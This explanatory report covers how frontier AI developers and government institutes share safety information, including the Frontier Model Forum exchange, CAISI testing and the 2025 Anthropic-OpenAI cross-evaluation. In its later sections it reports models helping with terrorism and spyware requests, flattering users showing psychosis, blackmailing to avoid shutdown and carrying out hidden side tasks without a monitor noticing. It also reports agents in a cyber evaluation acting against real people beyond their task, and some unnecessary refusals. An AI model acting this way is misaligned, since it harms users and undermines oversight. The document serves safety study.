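# Sharing AI safety information among competing developers and with government safety institutes

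## What is shared, who holds it and by which routes

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of them learns of dangers that its rivals and governments do not know about. A company's testers may find a way past its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring intended to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Its security staff may notice a criminal group using the model to write malware. Safety information is knowledge of this kind, covering how AI systems can fail or cause serious harm, how people misuse them, and how to prevent these problems.

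Since 2023, developers and governments have set up several routes for sharing safety information. They include an exchange run by an industry body, agreements under which government institutes test models before release, public reports on misuse, and laws that require companies to report incidents to an authority. Most of these routes depend on the consent of competing companies. Sharing is still useful because developers can revise their internal policies, which tie precautions to what a model can do, when they learn of a capability or risk that another company encountered first, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). Governments need the same information in enough detail to judge whether the precautions work.

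### The parties

Developers are the first to have most safety information because they do most of the testing. In November 2026, much of that testing still took place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Rivals and governments therefore learn of most results only if the developer chooses to share them or the law requires it.

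Leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit, in July 2023. They gave it a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI safety and risks, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In March 2025, all its member firms signed an agreement to share such information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information under it. The group does not include xAI, which also trains frontier models, or any Chinese developer. A second industry body may follow. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the US organisation that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027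 without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Its British counterpart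 is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Both institutes test models by agreement with the developers, whereas the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models.

Independent evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, also test frontier models, and what they can find out depends on how much access a developer gives them. The last party is the organisation or person attacked, who often holds the only record of what the attacker did on their systems. Attackers are usually people, but an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) can also do damage when it strays outside a test, so a testing body can be a source of incidents as well as a recipient of reports about them. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber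 evaluations had acted against real people beyond the limits of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made security changes, which it described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), partly to help others doing similar work.

### Six kinds of safety information

The FMF agreement covers three kinds of information, one of which is flaws in safeguards. The best-known example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Another is data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data so that the model later misbehaves. A developer's own testers may find a flaw first, or an outside researcher or a user may find it and post it online. Engineers at every company whose model has the same weakness need enough detail to reproduce the failure.

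Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models. Information about them includes who the attackers are, how they work, and indicators, which are technical traces, such as an address or account pattern, that other organisations can search for. A developer usually detects the activity first, through its own monitoring, though sometimes a victim does. Other developers need the information quickly because a user banned by one company can open an account with another.

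The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "capabilities of concern" for model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as those involving biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or acting without human control. The company that trains a model is normally the first to know it has such an ability, possibly well before release. Governments need to know so they can prepare defences, and rival developers need to know because their next models may well acquire the same ability.

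Test results, incidents and safety methods fall outside those categories. Test results overlap with capabilities of concern but also include reassuring findings. They are useful to others only with a description of the test, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Developers hold most test results, and institutes and independent evaluators hold the rest. Incidents are noticed by whoever was running the system or suffered the harm. Authorities need to hear of them, as does anyone running a similar system that could fail in the same way.

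Safety methods are the filters, monitoring techniques and test sets that work. Developers discover most of these on their own, and the companies with the smallest safety teams have the most to gain from them. The FMF has already used information from its exchange to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The FMF considers some of this material too sensitive to publish, so developers outside the exchange do not get it.

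### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum set out the differences in a May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

Information sharing here means a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in which participants both give and receive information. Its purpose is collective learning and prevention, so it takes place even when nothing has gone wrong. It is generally voluntary and therefore depends on trust. The FMF warns that its value falls quickly once participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage.

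In incident reporting, a company formally notifies a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. The notice is due within a set period, and information flows only from the company to the authority. A law or an order usually requires the report, though a company can also report voluntarily. The purpose is to help the authority oversee the industry by learning what is going wrong across it.

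Incident response means containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering, in real time and with incomplete knowledge. The affected developer's technical, legal and security staff lead it, and may bring in forensic consultants, outside lawyers or, in serious cases, government agencies. Who shares information with whom depends on whose help the staff need.

The FMF draws several design lessons from this. Receiving reports does not give an authority the staff to act on them. A company will say less in a sharing forum if speaking there could trigger a legal duty to report. Near-misses and odd signals below the threshold for a formal report should go through voluntary channels, because a duty to report everything would make the serious cases harder to find.

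Under that last rule, an authority hears of a near-miss only if the company decides to mention it. The FMF's members are among the companies that reporting laws would bind, so they have an interest in a high reporting threshold. Still, the worry about overloading regulators is fair. US agencies have tried a middle course. On 16 October 2026, NIST's renamed centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency asked organisations that train and test highly capable agents to share near-misses with government voluntarily, in addition to meeting any legal duties, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The FMF itself works only on sharing, and in slides prepared for a NIST workshop, which have the same title as its brief, it stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

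### Stovepiping, "need to know" and "need to share"

Stovepiping means keeping information inside one organisation or channel, so that nobody who could combine it sees it all. In writing about intelligence agencies, where the term is common, the standard example is the failure to detect the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. In late 1999 the US National Security Agency (NSA) analysed communications that involved a Khalid, a Nawaf and a Salem, and officials rightly suspected a group of operatives. The NSA's own database held enough information to identify one of them as Nawaf al Hazmi, and the State Department had a record of his US visa. But the NSA saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and "it waited to be asked", in the words of the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004). The future hijackers Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles on 15 January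 2000, and nobody had alerted the FBI. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests without an attending physician to make them work as a team. It did not claim that putting the two men on a watchlist would by itself have prevented the attacks.

The 9/11 Commission traced such cases to the "need to know" rule, under which officials must show that they need information before they receive it. The rule works only if someone can tell in advance who will need what. Incentives also discouraged sharing, since officials risked punishment for disclosing too much but not for disclosing too little. The Commission wanted to replace the rule with a culture of "need to share".

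Wide sharing also carries risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information*, between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users had access to a single secret network by 2011, and one soldier in Iraq reportedly copied many thousands of diplomatic cables that ended up on WikiLeaks. Mexico and Ecuador expelled US ambassadors over remarks in those cables, according to Miller's *The Death of Secrecy*. The State Department stopped putting its cables on the network. But alongside the leak, the Congressional Research Service also describes two cases from 2009 in which information was shared too narrowly. A Nigerian man boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb although his father had warned the US embassy about him, and the FBI and the Defense Department did not link what they knew about an army major before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood.

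As a partial solution, the 9/11 Commission proposed that agencies separate a report's content from its sources and methods when they write it. Many people could then see the content, and the few who needed the rest could request it, which would leave a record of who had seen it. Similarly, a developer can share the pattern of an attack without identifying the customer. The comparison is limited because a president can order intelligence agencies to open their databases to one another, but nobody has that authority over rival companies.

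### A jailbreak that may work on rivals' models

Suppose testers at one developer find a jailbreak that gets its model to answer questions about making a biological weapon. Rivals train their models by broadly similar methods, so the same jailbreak may work on theirs, but the developer cannot be sure without testing them. The developer can share the finding by several routes.

| Route | From and to | When | What the recipient gets | Who is left out |
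|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF exchange | Member firm to other members | When the finder chooses | Possibly the working input | xAI and other non-members |
| Testing a rival's model | Finder to one rival | During an exercise both firms agree to | The input and its effect on the rival's model | Everyone else, unless the firms publish |
| Government testing | Developer to CAISI or UK AISI | Before release, sometimes after | The model itself, often with weakened safeguards | Rivals |
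| Voluntary briefing | Developer to a government body | At any time | Whatever the developer decides to tell | Rivals and the public |
| Public misuse report | Developer to everyone | After it has dealt with the misuse | A general account of tactics | No one, attackers included |
| Incident report | Developer to an authority | Within a set period after a qualifying event | An account of the event | Rivals, unless the authority passes it on |

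The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) exchange fits this case best. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that member firms have shared whole repositories of jailbreaks with one another. A firm that receives a jailbreak may add it to its own tests, use it to improve its filters, or generate artificial training examples that teach its model to refuse. The agreement limits the firm to safety and security uses like these, so it may not search the material for ideas about a rival's product.

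It is much harder to say how fast the input would arrive. An outside review from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found the details of implementation and use unclear. The FMF has since confirmed that firms share and credits the exchange with concrete improvements, but its February update doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or the time they took to reach anyone. The FMF runs the exchange and is the only body to have publicly assessed its benefits. If the jailbreak also works on xAI's model, xAI will not learn of it through the exchange because it is not a member, although the FMF plans to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership.

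Testing the jailbreak on a rival's model would show whether it transfers. The finder could type it into the rival's public product, but the rival's monitoring might well flag that as an attack, which is one reason to arrange such tests in advance. Under such an arrangement, the rival alone receives the full results, at an agreed time.

Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or absent safeguards. Evaluators who have such a model do not need a jailbreak and are unlikely to discover one, but they can assess how much a jailbreak matters by testing whether the answers behind the safeguard would help someone build a weapon. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. CAISI also has agreements with five developers, including xAI, so it is well placed to try the same input on several companies' models if a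 developer briefs it on a jailbreak. Whether it may then warn the other developers depends on the terms of those agreements.

A public misuse report would cover a jailbreak only if someone outside the company has used it. OpenAI published seven such reports between February 2024 and June 2025, according to the July 2025 edition of the same Future of Life Institute survey. They covered topics such as phishing, malware and influence campaigns. Every developer could learn from such a report that a certain style of attack exists. The report would have to omit the working input, since attackers can read it too, so an engineer at a rival firm would need to reconstruct the jailbreak from the description.

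A flaw that testers found and nobody exploited would probably not lead to an incident report, because it is closer to a near-miss than to a qualifying event. The duty to report begins only once someone has used the flaw to do serious harm, and even then the notice goes to the authority. A short deadline can also mean that the company sends the first notice before it understands the cause. The voluntary request that the US agencies made in October 2026 does not cover such a flaw either, because it concerns agents that take significant actions which neither their operator nor an adversary directed, and in a jailbreak an adversary directs the model.

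Meanwhile, the developer will block the input and search its logs for earlier uses. If it finds an account that had already found the jailbreak and was asking about pathogens, the developer also holds information about a threat. Its rivals then need the account's indicators as well as the input, and they need both sooner.

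## Exchanging vulnerabilities and threats between developers

Before March 2025, a developer that found a jailbreak could warn its rivals, but no industry-wide agreement specified what it could send them or how they could use it. The FMF agreement set those terms for six companies.

### How the agreement came about

The FMF's founding mandate covered information sharing among companies, governments and other stakeholders. The much narrower agreement that its members signed twenty months later covers only sharing among the member companies.

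When the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced the signing of the agreement on 28 March 2025, it explained that it had spent roughly twelve months working with its members' technical experts and lawyers to define what the firms could exchange and to set up legal protections. Competitors need these protections because sharing information can expose them to antitrust claims. The agreement covers only serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. On that wording, a model's bias against some job applicants would fall outside the agreement, however harmful it was.

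Meanwhile, the FMF tested information sharing with material that was already public. It briefed members on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's misuse reports, and it helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other firms. Discussing public material carries little legal risk and helps researchers learn whom to contact, but it doesn't show whether a firm will share information its rivals could not have found themselves.

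The FMF still had the same six members on 4 June 2026, according to its executive director's statement to a US House subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). Meserole called the arrangement a voluntary "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the membership terms and that a future member might be able to join without signing it.

### What the three categories cover

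The agreement covers only vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern that are unique to frontier AI. An ordinary bug in a company's web server therefore falls outside it and is better shared through bodies such as the information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which firms in sectors like banking and energy already use to warn one another about cyberattacks.

The FMF's 2025 announcement named only types of vulnerability, such as jailbreaks, data poisoning and adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model misbehave). By February 2026 the FMF was referring to "information and artifacts", so members can evidently share the working material as well as a description of it.

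The FMF defines threats as attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models. Read strictly, this leaves out a good deal of misuse, such as when a fraudster pays for an account and gets persuasive emails just by asking. Meserole used the broader term "threat intelligence" in his testimony, so members may interpret the category more loosely than the published definition.

Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest category to share. A firm that tells its rivals what an unreleased model can do also reveals how far its research has progressed. The recipients have nothing to fix in response. They gain time to prepare, which is useful only if their own models are close behind.

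Incidents have no category of their own, so if an agent broke out of a test environment, its developer could describe the weakness the agent used as a vulnerability, or treat the escape as evidence of autonomy. The public definitions don't require either.

### How information moves between members

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) decides whether to submit information. The other members receive it in confidence and may use it only for safety and security. The FMF supplies the legal and technical infrastructure, which it built to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026.

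Little else about the procedure is public. The FMF has not published the text of the agreement or any rule for enforcing it. Outsiders can't tell whether every member receives every submission or whether the sender may choose who does. Nor can they tell whether recipients learn who sent it, how quickly they must act, or whether they must report back on what they did. The FMF has not said what would happen to a member that used a rival's submission to improve a product.

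Sharing is voluntary, so a member that keeps a dangerous flaw to itself probably breaks no promise. The agreement seems to work as a permission to share, which lets a willing researcher send a warning without first persuading the legal department, but it won't change the behaviour of a company that would rather stay silent.

No public record shows a route from this exchange to government. In 2025 the FMF restricted the information to member firms "at this stage", and in February 2026 it listed, as one of its aims, channels that would include governments. In June Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI. Each company briefs officials separately through these channels, so officials must work out whether two companies are describing the same attacker. It is unclear from public sources whether a firm may tell CAISI what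 it learned from a rival.

Meserole also said that companies hold back because they are unsure which security information antitrust and export control law allows them to share with one another, and whether information they volunteer to a government agency could later become public.

### What members say they have exchanged

Besides the jailbreak repositories, the FMF's February 2026 update listed security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols among what members had shared. Safety protocols are methods of defence and fit none of the three categories, so members seem to share somewhat more than the published scope requires. But the FMF gave no example of members sharing a threat or a capability of concern.

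The jailbreak repositories are the best evidence that members share information they have reason to withhold. A list of inputs that defeat a company's safeguards is embarrassing to give to a competitor, especially if some still work. The FMF has not said whether members share these lists before or after fixing their own models. Sharing them afterward reveals less about the sender's current weaknesses but leaves rivals with the same weakness exposed for longer.

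Meserole told the subcommittee that the exchange existed, what it covered and that all members took part, but he gave no count and named no cases. His examples of attackers using AI came from reports that Google and Anthropic had already published. The examples included state-linked groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, and malware that used general-purpose models to write malicious functions while it ran. Confidentiality may explain why he relied on public reports, but Congress still heard nothing from the exchange itself that it could use to judge it.

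Outsiders can check who the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) members are, when it made its announcements and what it has published. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three publications: the announcement of the signing, the February update and the May 2026 brief on terminology. Counts and delivery times are missing, and outsiders also can't check which firms contributed or whether any recipient fixed a vulnerability before an attacker used it.

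The FMF could publish most of this without revealing any jailbreaks. It could report the typical delay between discovery and sharing, how many members submitted something in each category, and what proportion of submissions led a recipient to change its safeguards. A raw count of submissions would be a poor measure because members could raise it by sending trivia. Meserole also argued that channels should favour meaningful signals over volume.

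He argued in his testimony that the cyber abilities of the newest models had followed a visible trend. In early 2025, for instance, researchers closely predicted the scores that models would reach a year later on a test of software engineering. Yet he said that policymakers had been relatively unaware of the trend, and he called their surprise a wake-up call. By then, offensive cyber ability had been within the scope of the FMF's agreement for over a year. The agreement did not promise to inform officials, so their surprise isn't a breach of it. But their surprise does suggest that exchange among companies and separate briefings to agencies had not given policymakers an accurate picture.

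### The exchange on adversarial distillation

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about adversarial distillation, in which others copy their models. This has become the best-known exchange of information between frontier developers.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It has many legitimate uses. It becomes adversarial when an outsider violates a company's terms of service by sending its model a very large number of prompts and training their own model on the answers. Meserole told Congress that the student can acquire the teacher's abilities this way without its safeguards.

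The three companies had each raised the problem separately two months before Bloomberg's report. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote about it to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Google's threat intelligence group published an account the same day. On 23 February Anthropic published a post on detecting and preventing distillation attacks. The FMF's progress update of 16 February did not mention distillation.

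An exchange is useful here because a careful copier spreads its requests across accounts, each of which can look like a heavy but ordinary customer. If one company shares the account pattern, the payment trail or the typical sequence of prompts, another can search its own logs for them. The same technique would help against a group seeking instructions for a weapon. The work on distillation may therefore be useful more widely, since staff who learn to exchange indicators about copiers could do the same for other attackers.

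The exchange is much weaker evidence of whether companies will share information that hurts them. Each of the three loses when an outsider copies a leading model, because the copy competes with all of them. The information concerns somebody else's misconduct, so the sender admits little about its own failings. A company that reports a dangerous ability in its unreleased model, or a safeguard that fails on a question about pathogens, takes a much greater commercial and legal risk. One would expect competitors with a common opponent to cooperate on distillation whether or not they cared about safety.

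There is still a safety argument for it. Meserole warned that foreign developers could catch up faster by copying, and that attackers linked to their governments could then use the resulting models against the United States. He also warned that if a developer releases a copied model openly, anyone can run it without safeguards that might prevent misuse. He even said that efforts to secure US critical infrastructure would be ineffective without parallel work on distillation.

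That goes too far, because attackers can misuse the original model without copying it, as several of Meserole's own examples suggest. He also noted that attackers have used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer accused of copying American ones, but that doesn't show that the abilities they used came from copying. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to people no company can monitor, and it also costs these companies money. They therefore have two motives for opposing it, which no one can separate using the public evidence.

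Meserole did not tell the subcommittee what the three companies had exchanged or whether the exchange had stopped any copying. He said that legal clarity on distillation would be especially valuable, which implies that the firms were unsure how much they could legally share even where their interests coincide.

### Developers outside the exchange

xAI was still outside the FMF in June 2026, and Meserole did not report that the planned trial of sharing with non-members had begun. Until it does, a user whom a member bans can move to xAI's model without any warning following through the exchange. The members also miss what xAI's security staff see.

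A Chinese developer seems unlikely to join the FMF soon. The members suspect some Chinese firms of copying them, so they are unlikely to tell those firms how they detect it. Export control law is another obstacle, at least until the US government provides the guidance that Meserole requested. A jailbreak found in an American model may well work on a Chinese one, but without membership, the Chinese model's developers have to find it themselves or read about it once it is public.

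Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't force a fix onto those copies or see what people do with them. It therefore has few indicators to share, and it can use a rival's jailbreak only to improve the next version. Early warning about capabilities of concern would matter more to such a developer than to other developers, because it can't withdraw a release that turns out to be dangerous. Meta, an FMF member, has released open-weight models, but many other makers of such models are outside the FMF.

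Ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, have also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They promised to provide early warnings, allow some independent testing and disclose the abilities and risks of their frontier models. Six national governments signed as well, but Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed when BetaKit reported the declaration. It was also unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A signatory outside the FMF, such as Mistral, now has a promise of warnings from two FMF members, but the FMF's confidentiality rules may well prevent those two from passing on what they learned from the other four.

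### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The standards body that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The Straits Times reported that in July he called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits.

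Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the federal government to oversee their planned standards authority. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the draft won too little support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Officials then told the three companies to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved.

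Most of what follows comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and other outlets repeated it without independently confirming it. The safety watchdog that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly building is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside organisations that test models before release and write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also define what the developers' voluntary safety commitments require in practice and set the qualifications for independent auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

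SAFA's reported functions do not include exchanging jailbreaks or indicators, so it would not replace the FMF's exchange. The two would overlap on standards, since the FMF already writes guidance on good practice. 李 describes SAFA as the more forceful of the two, able to take part directly in testing. In June Meserole advised policymakers to build on existing information channels rather than set up new institutions, but by September three of the FMF's six members were planning one. His advice was about information channels, which SAFA's rules for reporting incidents would also affect.

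SAFA's relation to CAISI is less settled, and members of the working group disagree about whether SAFA should run its own tests. Some think that CAISI lacks the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to do further evaluations. These could find dangers that CAISI misses. But unless SAFA had a duty to pass on its results, the more thorough ones could stay with a body that the tested companies set up and probably pay for. The public accounts mention no such duty.

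The companies modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' self-regulator. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA, by contrast, would start without government oversight, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. A frontier developer that disliked SAFA's rules could presumably stay out.

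Some rivals instead fear that SAFA will be hard to ignore and will favour its founders. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The worry is plausible because SAFA would set the thresholds that decide which models need evaluation, and the cost of tests and audits would weigh more on a small company than on Google. If customers or governments came to expect SAFA's approval, a company without it would lose business under rules it had no part in writing.

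Under the reported plan, Meta and many developers of open models would not take part in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could cover their models later if they became capable enough. These developers would avoid the early costs but have no early influence. Cohere and Meta have commercial reasons to resist a body led by their competitors, and the three companies have commercial reasons to lead one. The working group had not decided on membership rules when The Information published its report, and the fairness of the complaint will depend largely on those rules.

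Meta signed the FMF's agreement, yet Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he believes each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. The FMF's exchange leaves safety decisions to each firm, which may be why Meta could sign.

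Meta did join the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Only three developers take part in all four arrangements.

| Developer | FMF exchange (June 2026) | CAISI testing agreement (May 2026) | Planning SAFA (September 2026) | White House accord (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
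| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes, through its owner SpaceX |
| Cohere, Mistral | No | No | No | No |
| Chinese developers | No | No | No | No |

Government bodies are moving into the areas that SAFA would cover. A federal task force on AI held its first meeting in October 2026. One of its committees is to develop ways for developers to notify the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. If the committee succeeds, officials would receive some of the information that FMF members now send only to one another.

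The accord's timetable is also ahead of SAFA's. At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will therefore probably choose auditors before SAFA has set any qualifications for them. CNA's account of the meeting gives SAFA no role. One news aggregator claimed that SAFA had launched in October, but this is unconfirmed, and as of December 2026 SAFA is most safely described as a plan with a target date of early 2027 at the latest.

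## Testing a competitor's models

Through the FMF exchange, companies share only what they have already noticed about their models or attackers. A rival's testers may notice something else, because they use different tests and start from different assumptions. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's. Both companies have since replaced the models, so the scores only show how 2025 models behaved. The design is still worth studying because nobody has published another exercise like it.

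### How the companies set up the exercise

The tests examined alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The researchers wanted to know which harmful actions a model might attempt in a difficult situation. They did not estimate how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Customers could already use all six models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, too late for the exercise.

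Each company tested the other's models through the API, the interface that customers' software uses to send prompts to a model. The results therefore describe the models and not the ChatGPT or Claude apps, which can add instructions and filters. Both companies relaxed some filters outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, but they left the safeguards trained into the models in place.

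The two companies did not have quite equal access. OpenAI could read the reasoning that the Claude models wrote before answering, and it quoted some of it. Anthropic could not see this reasoning for OpenAI's models, so it had to leave out every test that depends on it. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best.

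Each company chose its own tests and changed them as little as possible. Anthropic relied mainly on an AI "auditor", a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse. The auditor invented situations from 250 starting instructions and played the users. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with the models, and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude then scored the conversations, normally with the identity of the tested model hidden, and researchers read a selection. OpenAI used four groups of tests, on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts and deception. It had built the deception tests with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator whose head, Marius Hobbhahn, also helped arrange the exercise.

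The two companies exchanged results before publishing, which Bowman and colleagues say was meant to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings about either company's models. Neither company has described a procedure for settling disagreements, so the exchange looks more like a check for errors than a right to veto.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

The auditor found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with harmful requests when the system prompt encouraged it. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a product's developer gives the model before the user types anything. Both models gave detailed answers to simulated users who wanted to plan terrorist attacks, make drugs or write spyware. A direct request usually worked, though sometimes the auditor had to try again or offer a flimsy excuse. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and Claude Sonnet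 4 was about as cautious as o3.

The models also helped with less serious misconduct. In one conversation, a simulated financial firm wanted higher fees from a 68-year-old retired widow who had said she worried about volatility. GPT-4.1 recommended putting 55% of her money in shares, including leveraged funds and cryptocurrency. It estimated that this would raise the firm's annual fees from about 1% of her savings to around 3%.

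Caution sometimes led to unnecessary refusals. Claude judged that o3 had refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

The ranking also depended on the auditing tool. Anthropic ran another auditor, based on Sonnet 4, that chose its own lines of attack in 50 runs on each model. In those runs o3 did no better than the Claude models. The written findings are also inconsistent about o4-mini. The summary describes both o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models overall, but the section on the main auditor groups o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures.

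Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users too much. Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who showed signs of psychosis or mania. All the models did this at least occasionally, most often Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Usually the model first disagreed and suggested that the user seek help, then became encouraging after the user ignored the advice for a few turns, so a test with only one question and answer would miss the problem.

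To test for self-preservation, Anthropic used fictional scenarios in which a model could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being switched off. o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had to modify the scenario for those two models, so their rates can't be compared with the others'. Across the standard scenarios, GPT-4.1 behaved harmfully about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models, and GPT-4o about as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

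According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, UK AISI argued in July 2025 that many tests of this type rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. A month earlier, Aengus Lynch, who led Anthropic's blackmail study, had defended such demonstrations as a way to show people what the risks look like. Bowman and colleagues themselves advise using the scenarios only as proof that a behaviour can occur. That is enough to warn a rival that its model will behave a certain way under pressure, but not to rank companies.

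Anthropic also tested whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to its own software, which discarded the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between turns and so made them less capable.

### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

An instruction hierarchy ranks the instructions a model should obey, with its built-in rules first, the product developer's instructions second and the user's third. OpenAI tested whether models follow this order by hiding a password in the system prompt and trying to talk the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 in long conversations where the user pushed against the developer's instructions. But human testers had found those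 conversations by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word on Claude. Testers who spent the same time attacking Claude might have exposed other weaknesses.

To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each. The Claude models scored somewhat lower than o3 and o4-mini, but when researchers read the failures, they concluded that the automatic grader had caused most of the difference. It often marked an answer as a failure when the model declined indirectly. In one case, it recorded a successful jailbreak when a landlord asked how to hide his prejudice against some tenants and Opus 4 instead explained lawful ways to screen applicants.

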